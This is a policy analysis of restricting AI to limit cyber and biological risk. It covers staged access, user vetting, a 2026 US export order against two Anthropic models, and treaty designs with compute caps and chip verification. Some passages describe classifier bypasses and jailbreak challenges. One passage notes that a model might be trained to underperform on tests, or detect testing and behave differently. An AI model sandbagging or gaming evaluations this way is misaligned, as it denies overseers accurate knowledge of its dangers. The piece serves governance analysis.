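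The argument depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If world output is $110 trillion a year, losing half of it for ten years costs $550 trillion. To break even, the $150 billion restriction would then need to lower the yearly probability of disaster by less than 0.03 percentage points. No existing forecast is precise enough to show whether a restriction would achieve that. The same arithmetic could also justify restricting almost any technology that someone can connect to the end of civilisation.

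The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He worries that unlikely extreme cases lead to bad policy, and says he has not yet seen data showing that small groups can do increasing damage with germs, hacking or other means. AISI's tests now show rapid growth in what models can do to simulated networks, which partly addresses his objection on cyber risk. But the tests measure ability, not damage, and there is no comparable data series for biology.

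Bostrom's remedies could be catastrophic. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack, at perhaps $140 per person a year. He admits that this surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If the system lowered the yearly chance of devastation by 0.03 points but raised the chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny by as much, it would have no net benefit. Bostrom doesn't settle whether the protection would outweigh the added risk, and claims only to have found one more reason for stronger governance.

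The hypothesis fits biological risk better than cyber risk, since a computer intrusion is much less likely to kill a sixth of humanity. But Bostrom also describes technologies that would tempt rival states to strike first, and cyberattacks on nuclear command systems could have that effect. Policing individuals would not help much there, and the nuclear powers would need an agreement with each other.

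### Resilience or non-proliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make societies better at withstanding attacks than try to keep powerful AI from spreading, an approach they call non-proliferation. They use the term to cover licences for building models, bans on open weights and chip export controls. For cyber risk, their alternative includes paying people who report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems with AI. For biological risk, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

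Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to non-proliferation is that it depends on a single barrier. Controls on nuclear weapons could concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. If somebody steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on the barrier has little else to protect it. A government trying to keep the barrier in place might have to restrict open models, then commercial access, and perhaps where AI researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

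They also recall the American attempt to control encryption software. The government limited its export and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers.

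Supporters and opponents of restriction disagree less about cyber risk than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that limiting automated flaw-finding would be counterproductive unless the offence-defence balance changed. It probably has changed for software maintained by a few volunteers. In their 2026 essay, they accept that AI may upset the balance again, that limiting access might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Supporters of staged access can agree with all of this. The disagreement is about lasting restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against those is strong because defenders need the same models and open-weight versions soon follow.

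Resilience is a less complete substitute for restriction in biology than in cybersecurity. Screening DNA orders should come first, because it burdens few people. But the experts surveyed in 2025 forecast that risk would fall greatly if screening were combined with closed, well-protected models. They did not say that screening alone would be enough.

Governments have also been slow to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this and blame the US federal government's difficulty in passing laws and coordinating its agencies. Milder measures can't protect anyone if governments don't carry them out, but governments that can't organise DNA screening at home may not do any better at enforcing a worldwide limit on AI.

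### Lost benefits and excluded countries

Restrictions can cause deaths by delaying medicine. In the 2025 survey, the extra risk from AI amounted to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, assuming a typical epidemic kills 100,000 people. If a restriction removed all of that risk but delayed treatments that would have saved 5,000 lives a year, it would do more harm than good on this minimum estimate. If a typical epidemic killed ten million people, however, the extra risk would be 120,000 expected deaths a year, and the restriction would be well worth having. Nobody has reliably measured the size of a typical epidemic or the number of lives that delayed treatments would have saved.

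Abiri thinks good rules can help innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This argument is a reasonable defence of safety tests or reporting rules, which leave the product on the market, but it is much less convincing for a ban or a compute cap, which are meant to prevent some models from existing.

Restrictions may also harm countries that did nothing to create the danger. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* (2026) warns that rules that raise barriers for new companies could force countries such as India to rely on foreign AI. India's national AI programme has a budget of $1.2 billion, so a limit that left today's leaders in place could make it very hard for India to catch up.

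These countries would also benefit from fewer pandemics, but perhaps not enough to make up for their losses. Suppose a restriction brings the world $200 billion of benefits a year and costs $150 billion, and that countries without frontier developers receive $20 billion of the benefits and bear $40 billion of the cost. They lose $20 billion, while the others gain $70 billion. The others could compensate them in full and still be $50 billion better off. The compensation could be money, vaccines or access to defensive models. Without it, the restriction leaves poorer countries worse off because of a danger that richer ones created.

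A narrow biological limit does better on this test than a broad cyber limit, because it burdens a small number of laboratories and developers rather than every country that needs good models to protect its own networks.

### Who gets to decide

A restriction gives power to whoever enforces it. The American order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, for example, gave the people affected no say. Governments may use such powers for commercial or military advantage, and companies may use them to keep out competitors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually capture the regulation meant to control them. It notes that Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, is preparing to sell shares, wants an exemption from competition law so that AI companies can agree to limit their progress. He also wants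 the United States to widen its lead over China while slowing down.

Concentrating AI development in a few companies can make the technology less safe. When many applications depend on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the access needed to study those models properly.

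Power could also become concentrated if AI is left unrestricted. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that whichever country wins a race to superintelligence could dominate the rest. Commercial interests can also favour deregulation, which Abiri thinks companies promote to avoid accountability. Self-interest is a reason to check the arguments for and against restriction carefully, but it doesn't refute either.

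Legitimacy also depends on what people can reasonably accept. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Almost everyone accepts a ban on making biological weapons, but many reasonable people reject the forecasts used to justify limiting general-purpose AI. But when a company publishes a dangerous model, people abroad bear a risk they never agreed to. A fair procedure would have to hear from both them and the people who want to use the model.

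### Why the answer may differ for the two risks

The case for restriction depends mostly on three premises: that AI adds substantial risk, that restriction would reduce that risk, and that the side effects are acceptable. The evidence that AI adds to cyber risk is fairly good. But the case for a lasting restriction fails mainly on the second premise, because the restriction would hinder defenders and other developers would soon catch up. A delay of a few months is easier to justify if defenders use the time.

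For biological risk, the first of these premises is the weakest, but a restriction could be much narrower and therefore cheaper. Suppose a limit on the most dangerous biological abilities costs $3 billion a year, and a catastrophe would again cost $15 trillion. The limit would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the total risk in the more sceptical survey. Even someone who accepts that survey could reasonably support this limit but reject one that costs $150 billion a year.

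The case for restricting AI because of biological risk assumes that developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. If a model would help an attacker mainly through its general skill at reasoning and troubleshooting, a narrow limit won't prevent that help. A limit broad enough to prevent it would block much more medical research, and the case for restriction would be much weaker.

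## Restricting who can use a model

A few months' delay for cyber abilities and a narrow limit on dangerous biology both allow the model to exist but control who may use it. Companies and the American government tried several such controls in 2026, so there is some record to judge them by.

### Four ways to limit access

Under staged access, the company chooses who uses a model first, sometimes with a government's help. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing and, according to IDM, made each new partner meet its security requirements before using Mythos Preview. Everyone else had to wait, including capable defenders unknown to the company.

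Under user vetting, people apply for access instead of being invited. According to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic blocks some requests for everyone, such as writing ransomware, because defenders have almost no use for them. It blocks others, such as exploiting a flaw, only until it has verified that the user is a defender. For biology, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Such checks favour people with an employer, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program at home may have trouble passing them.

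A nationality-based licence is a government's decision. The company needs official permission before any foreigner may use the model.

A limit on open-weight release keeps the weights with the developer, who can then watch for misuse and close accounts.

| Measure | Who decides | Who goes without | What attackers can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged access | The company, sometimes with its government | Defenders outside the first group | Use other models, or wait |
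| User vetting | The company | People without an institution or papers | Pose as defenders, or get round the safeguards |
| Nationality-based licence | One government | All foreigners, including allies | Work from inside the country, or use foreign models |
| No open-weight release | The developer or its government | People who must run or modify the model themselves | Use weights that someone else has published |

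### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards. The safeguards relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks), though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

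Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he required a licence before the company provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

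Lutnick's order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The company therefore shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order did not require it to cut them off.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence and also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again before Fable 5, presumably because officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted the classifiers.

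The Commerce Department removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company had also trained a new classifier. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

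### The legal grounds and the objections

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, and his letter named China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details.

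Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, doubt that these provisions extend that far. The department had previously treated model weights as a controlled technology, but never a model itself. In three opinions published since 2009, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it lacked the power. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the statutes seem broad enough at first glance but agrees that their application to AI services is unsettled.

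Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. When the company repeated the work in Amazon's report, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If this is right, the bypass added almost no risk, and a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody can yet make a model that fully resists jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

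The administration gives a different account. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that they then acted "reluctantly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Officials also couldn't have known on 12 June what two weeks of testing would show. Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic, because the company named the models it had compared and the government published nothing in reply. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the claim that CAISI found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic, not CAISI.

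### A national restriction with worldwide effect

The June order took a model away from users in every country where Anthropic sold it, although no other government had agreed to the order. A state that hosts a frontier developer can therefore restrict a closed model within hours and without a treaty.

Lutnick's letter is a poor example of a restriction justified by shared risk. He wanted to keep an ability from rival states, so he restricted users by nationality. Someone worried about ransomware would restrict them by what they were likely to do. Under the letter's terms, a Canadian hospital's security team needed a licence even though an American criminal did not. American organisations also regained access first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners, although fixes for any flaws they found in shared software would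 protect Americans too.

The order may have made later ones less effective. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies would learn not to rely on American AI. If they switch to Chinese open-weight models, future US orders will affect fewer of them.

This case may be unrepresentative, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and may have treated it more harshly than it would have treated a competitor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the company was now blacklisted by the Pentagon as too dangerous for the government's own use and subject to a licensing rule as too dangerous for foreigners. Eighteen days were also too few to show whether withholding the models reduced attacks.

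### Executive Order 14409 and the releases that followed

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump signed a much milder measure. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The definition does not include biological abilities.

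Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department nevertheless imposed a licence requirement under an older law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps in the voluntary testing scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the dangers. Collecting sensitive details about models in government systems also gives spies a target. Outsiders can't tell how well the scheme deals with these problems. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House completed the framework on 3 August but did not disclose its tests or starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing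 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the document was still unpublished in September.

Companies also had more reason to comply with voluntary requests after June, when Anthropic lost its newest product overnight. The White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written after the White House and leading companies agreed on voluntary commitments in the autumn, objects that companies still don't know when the government may intervene or with what tools.

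Staged release has become routine. On 22 June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security companies. It scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5, so on this measure the restricted version was only slightly better. In September, Anthropic again released two models, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By late November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

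Restrictions now depend more on the safeguards around a model than on withholding it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a cyber test on which Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells generally, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off. A model open to ordinary customers thus has more of the dangerous ability than one that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners, and only the safeguards keep those customers from using it. This is much better for defenders, who can get more help by passing a check instead of waiting for an invitation. But a serious jailbreak would do more harm than if the public had only a weaker model.

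### Joshua Saxe's case against restriction

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) says he thinks policies of this kind make people less safe. Because attackers and defenders can use the same models, he argues, the outcome depends on who adopts them faster. He expects defenders to gain more because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. They also have more room to improve, since skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods.

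He adds that attackers can use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind closed ones. Anyone can strip out their safety training and then train them further for hacking. He doubts that serious attackers will rely on closed models, whose makers watch for abuse. Restricting closed models would therefore mainly affect defenders. He would make frontier cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

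Saxe's argument about defenders outside the first group is strong, but other parts of his case are weaker. He wrote on 1 July that no crisis had occurred, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His claim that attackers avoid monitored models is in tension with a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude for espionage, although Anthropic caught the group. His point about skilled teams also leaves out unskilled attackers. A gang that couldn't previously break into a hospital may gain more from AI than the hospital does.

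Supporters of staged access reply that defenders need only a temporary advantage. Writing in The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence official presents Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme as early attempts to let defenders find and fix flaws first. The official cites the Five Eyes' warning that such abilities were months from wide availability, which makes the head start short but also urgent. The official concedes that models need people to direct them, and that hospitals and utilities have few who can.

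### Which facts decide between them

The model of the race to find a flaw, again with invented numbers, shows where the two sides differ. Attackers and defenders each find a given flaw at a rate of 0.02 a month with old tools and 0.2 with the new AI model, and repair takes three months. Under staged access, selected defenders have the AI model for six months before everyone else. The table gives the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is repaired.

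| Policy and software | Attackers have no comparable model for six months | Attackers already have one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone at once | 73% | 73% |
| Staged access, software that selected defenders look after | 34% | 73% |
| Staged access, all other software | 69% | 89% |

If attackers have to wait for the model, staged access helps a great deal where the selected defenders work and does no harm elsewhere. If attackers already have a comparable model, staged access helps the selected defenders no more than immediate release would, and everyone else has to search for vulnerabilities with older tools than the attackers have.

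So the most important fact is whether attackers have a comparable model, followed by how much software the selected defenders look after. If they look after a fifth of it, staged access does better on average until the chance that attackers have such a model reaches a little over 40 percent. If they look after half, the threshold is about 70 percent.

The speed of repair matters here too. Excluded defenders lose out only if they would have used the model. A water company with nobody to operate Mythos 5 is no better or worse off without it, which somewhat weakens Saxe's case.

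The evidence favours a short period of staged access after a jump in ability as large as Mythos Preview's in April. Most criminals probably had nothing comparable, because the best open-weight models trailed by months, and companies such as Mozilla repaired the flaws they found. The evidence doesn't favour restricting access to Fable 5 in June over an ability that a Chinese model shared, or keeping most of the world's defenders waiting for half a year. The volunteers behind open-source software need both early access and help with repairs, but an invitation list is most likely to miss them.

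### The same measures for biology

Access limits suit biology better than cybersecurity in one respect, because far fewer people need the dangerous functions. A smaller programme also admits fewer dangerous users. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends harm and vetting stops four out of five such applicants. A programme for 2,000 biologists would then admit 0.04 dangerous users on average, and one for two million software maintainers and security staff would admit 40. But one dangerous biologist could do far more harm than one dangerous hacker, so the checks on biologists need to be stricter.

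Vetting works least well against insiders. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would have passed any check of affiliation and research purpose. So a company has to keep monitoring users after it approves them. Partly for this reason, Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default.

In practice, the limits have been broader than the number of dangerous projects would suggest. When Fable 5 came out, it passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of topics related to weapons, but no longer thought that was enough. One reason was another test with Dyno Therapeutics' data, in which the model predicted well how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.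 Anthropic admitted that the new limit was too broad and said it had prioritized releasing the model quickly.

Biologists without access to a frontier model may lose a lot. Anthropic says its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates. These results are early and self-reported, but they suggest what an excluded laboratory could be missing. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some legitimate researchers. The program reduces that friction for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so a small university in a poor country may find it hard to qualify.

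A head start is also less useful in biology, which has no quick equivalent of a software patch. Limits aimed at biological risk therefore have to last much longer to be useful, whereas those aimed at cyber risk can provide most of their benefit in a few months.

### How long access limits last

Restricting access to a closed model prevents misuse only until attackers can download a comparable one. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held, a model that appeared in April would have open-weight equivalents between August and November. Anthropic also expected a short delay, and said when it expanded Glasswing that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner".

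Once an open-weight model has the restricted ability, the restriction does more harm than good, because attackers can use the open model without supervision while honest users are denied the monitored one. Companies should therefore drop a cyber restriction when tests show that such an open-weight model exists. They can apply a new restriction to each stronger model, which helps defenders stay ahead of attackers if they fix vulnerabilities quickly but does little for those who don't.

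Developers can lengthen the lead a little by guarding against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for this, because the competitor might release the resulting model without safeguards. Export rules help less. The American rule for weights, which the government doesn't enforce, exempted published weights because, as Reddie explains, nobody can contain them after publication. A government could instead forbid its developers to publish weights, though an American ban wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

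Saxe thinks such a ban would do more harm than good. If American companies stop publishing good models, he argues, people who want open weights will use Chinese ones, and those models will run commands on servers across democratic countries. He considers this a greater danger than the help American weights would give attackers. The worry is reasonable, because nobody can inspect a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. But he gives no evidence that any Chinese model contains hidden sabotage, and a company can limit what a model can do on its servers. His comparison also covers only cyber risk. Drawing users away from Chinese models is a much weaker justification for publishing weights that would help people build a pathogen.

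The four-to-seven-month figure is only a rough guide for biology, because AISI measured it on cyber tasks. Once a comparable open model was released, vetting the users of closed models would stop only attackers who couldn't run the open one. Access to dangerous biological abilities will stay limited only if every developer who could publish model weights with those abilities chooses not to or is required not to.

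## Restricting development by international agreement

Access limits work only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, so several proposals would limit what developers may build. One country would gain little by restricting development alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that left out everyone else might gain a couple of years.

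Governments could choose between four designs, or combine them.

| Design | What it forbids | What it allows | Effect on cyber risk | Effect on biological risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Using AI to develop such weapons | Every model and every other use | None | Small, unless states add duties for companies |
| Capability thresholds | Models above an agreed level of danger that lack agreed safeguards | Less capable models, and dangerous ones with safeguards | Could give defenders time to patch | Could cover any dangerous model, however small |
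| International licensing | Large training runs without approval | Approved runs and all smaller ones | Better testing and protection against theft | The same, but misses small biological tools |
| Compute cap | Training above a fixed amount of computation | Existing models and small new ones | Slows new abilities but leaves current ones | Slows general models but misses small biological tools |

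### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

The narrowest proposal is Dario Amodei's, made in September, to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. He had called for laws against this use in June, together with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*.

Since the Biological Weapons Convention already binds governments, the new ban would mostly affect private individuals and AI companies. It could criminalize asking a model for help with a biological weapon, which might let police act before the person obtains a pathogen. It could also require companies to refuse and report these requests.

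Compliance would be hard to check. The Convention has no verification system, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as essentially a gentleman's agreement. A ban on using AI would be even harder to verify, because people can run an open-weight model at home, where nobody sees what they ask. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei also proposed common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents. These measures would probably reduce risk more than the ban, because they would apply to models before anyone misused them.

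### Capability thresholds

Common tests would restrict development if states agreed on what developers must do in response to the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk scales suggest how this might work. A model that could significantly help an undergraduate make a known biological weapon would need safeguards and protection against theft. If a model could replace the world's scarce experts, its developer would have to withhold it or halt training until the safeguards were good enough. A model that could break into many hardened systems would go to defenders first.

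This design restricts the dangerous ability itself, so it could cover a small biological tool as well as a huge general model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds that such limits might never need relaxing, because they would allow safe models however much computation went into them. But Finke points out that nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that withstands deliberate evasion. States would also disagree about which economically valuable abilities to leave unrestricted.

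Testing saved versions of a model during training would reveal some dangerous abilities before the model is finished, and Belfield expects regulators to require such tests. A developer could still train a model to do badly on them, or the model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Tests of safeguards can be misleading too. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have approved those safeguards.

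### Licences under an international agency

Belfield proposes introducing national licensing gradually, with an international agency certifying each country's system. At first, companies would only notify their government of a planned training run. Later, they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do, and regulators might eventually refuse permission.

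A licence could also require protection against model theft. RAND ranks AI companies' security on a five-level scale. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Better security would help with both cyber and biological risk, since a thief can use a stolen model without its safeguards.

Besides enforcing rules, the agency would promote research and share AI's benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. Access to advanced chips would be a stronger incentive. Belfield thinks the chip supply is easier to control than nuclear equipment. The nuclear goods under export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record it in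 a registry, and later add random audits.

How much licensing reduces risk depends on which applications regulators refuse. A national regulator that wants its country's companies to beat foreign competitors might approve every application, and an international agency would have to be willing to say when this happens.

### The compute cap of Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think that it could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

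The treaty would let anyone carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

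Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same scale more capable. For the second reason, they would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as self-driving cars and drug discovery, could continue.

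Within 120 days, owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. (An H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The owners would keep the chips and could run existing models on them under supervision. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Taiwan would have to cooperate, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan might be unable to sign the treaty, but it could still accept chip inspections, as it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

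The United States and China would lead the organisation, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body could change the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency, but would then need both countries' approval.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty lacks political support and sketch a way to reach it in stages. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them. The full treaty would come in the fourth stage, followed by a fifth for solving the safety problems and a sixth for building superintelligence.

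The early stages could make a cyber crisis between states less dangerous even if the later stages never happened. But a promise not to attack first means little if nobody can tell who attacked, or if states disagree about what counts as an attack.

### How well the cap fits cyber and biological risk

Scher and colleagues argue that people who aren't worried about superintelligence should also support a halt, because it would reduce misuse. They are partly right. A halt would prevent general models much better than today's, and such models would probably be more useful to hackers and to people designing pathogens. Defenders would also not face a better attacker every few months while they repaired the flaws that existing models can find.

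But the cap would leave attackers with existing models. Zero Energy's solvers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could stay in use, and nobody can recall the published weights of Kimi K3. Operators can also improve a hacking agent without training it, by writing better instructions, giving it better tools or letting it try more often. The draft treaty doesn't count prompting as training. Someone could also retrain an open-weight model for hacking without approval if this took less than 10²² FLOP.

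Specialised biological tools may also fit under the cap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data. A design tool with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion pieces of genetic sequence, would therefore need about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or a twenty-fourth of the cap. A developer would need approval for this run, but someone who ignored the rule could finish it in about a month on 16 H100s, the largest group that anyone may keep undeclared. A tool with 1 billion parameters trained on the same data would not need approval.

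These sizes are hypothetical, and a tool that small might not be dangerous. Still, the treaty would encourage research closely related to the biological danger, because it exempts drug discovery and the technical body could let medical models exceed the cap. Inspectors could pause a run that produced worrying abilities, but they would need to know which biological abilities to worry about, and a treaty against superintelligence might not specify them.

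Governments could add a rule for any model trained on data about dangerous viruses, whatever its size. That rule would address biological risk more directly than the cap and wouldn't depend on it. The cap would help more if attackers benefited mainly from a general model's reasoning and troubleshooting, since those abilities have so far improved with the scale of training.

### Finding the chips

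To verify a cap, inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can detect large data centres by their size, heat and power lines. The table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful ways for foreigners to find them |
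| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, whistle-blowers |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, whistle-blowers |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, whistle-blowers |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, whistle-blowers |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Whistle-blowers, monitoring of the black market |

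The hardest case is a site with about 1,000 chips, which satellites may miss and which could break the cap in 12 days. The largest sites could break it in hours but are hard to hide, while a site with only 16 chips would be easy to hide but would take two years. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to declare all their clusters, but Scher and colleagues' own timetable for finding them doesn't get to the smallest until the second year.

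Chip smuggling makes the cap harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Even the lower figure would be enough to exceed the cap in an afternoon if the chips were all in one place. Owners of scattered chips might still combine them over the internet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that better methods for training across several sites could let groups of about 5,000 chips work as one. They therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

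### Checking what the chips do

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to rule out forbidden training. One method is to account for the chips' time. A data centre records every job, and inspectors check the record by rerunning some jobs on computers that both sides trust. The owner then shows that the remaining chip time is too little for forbidden training.

The lower the limit, the more complete this record has to be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, or about 312 times a year. To rule out even a single violation, its owner would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the chips' time. The same data centre could reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only about three times a year, so accounting for 68 percent of the chips' time would be enough.

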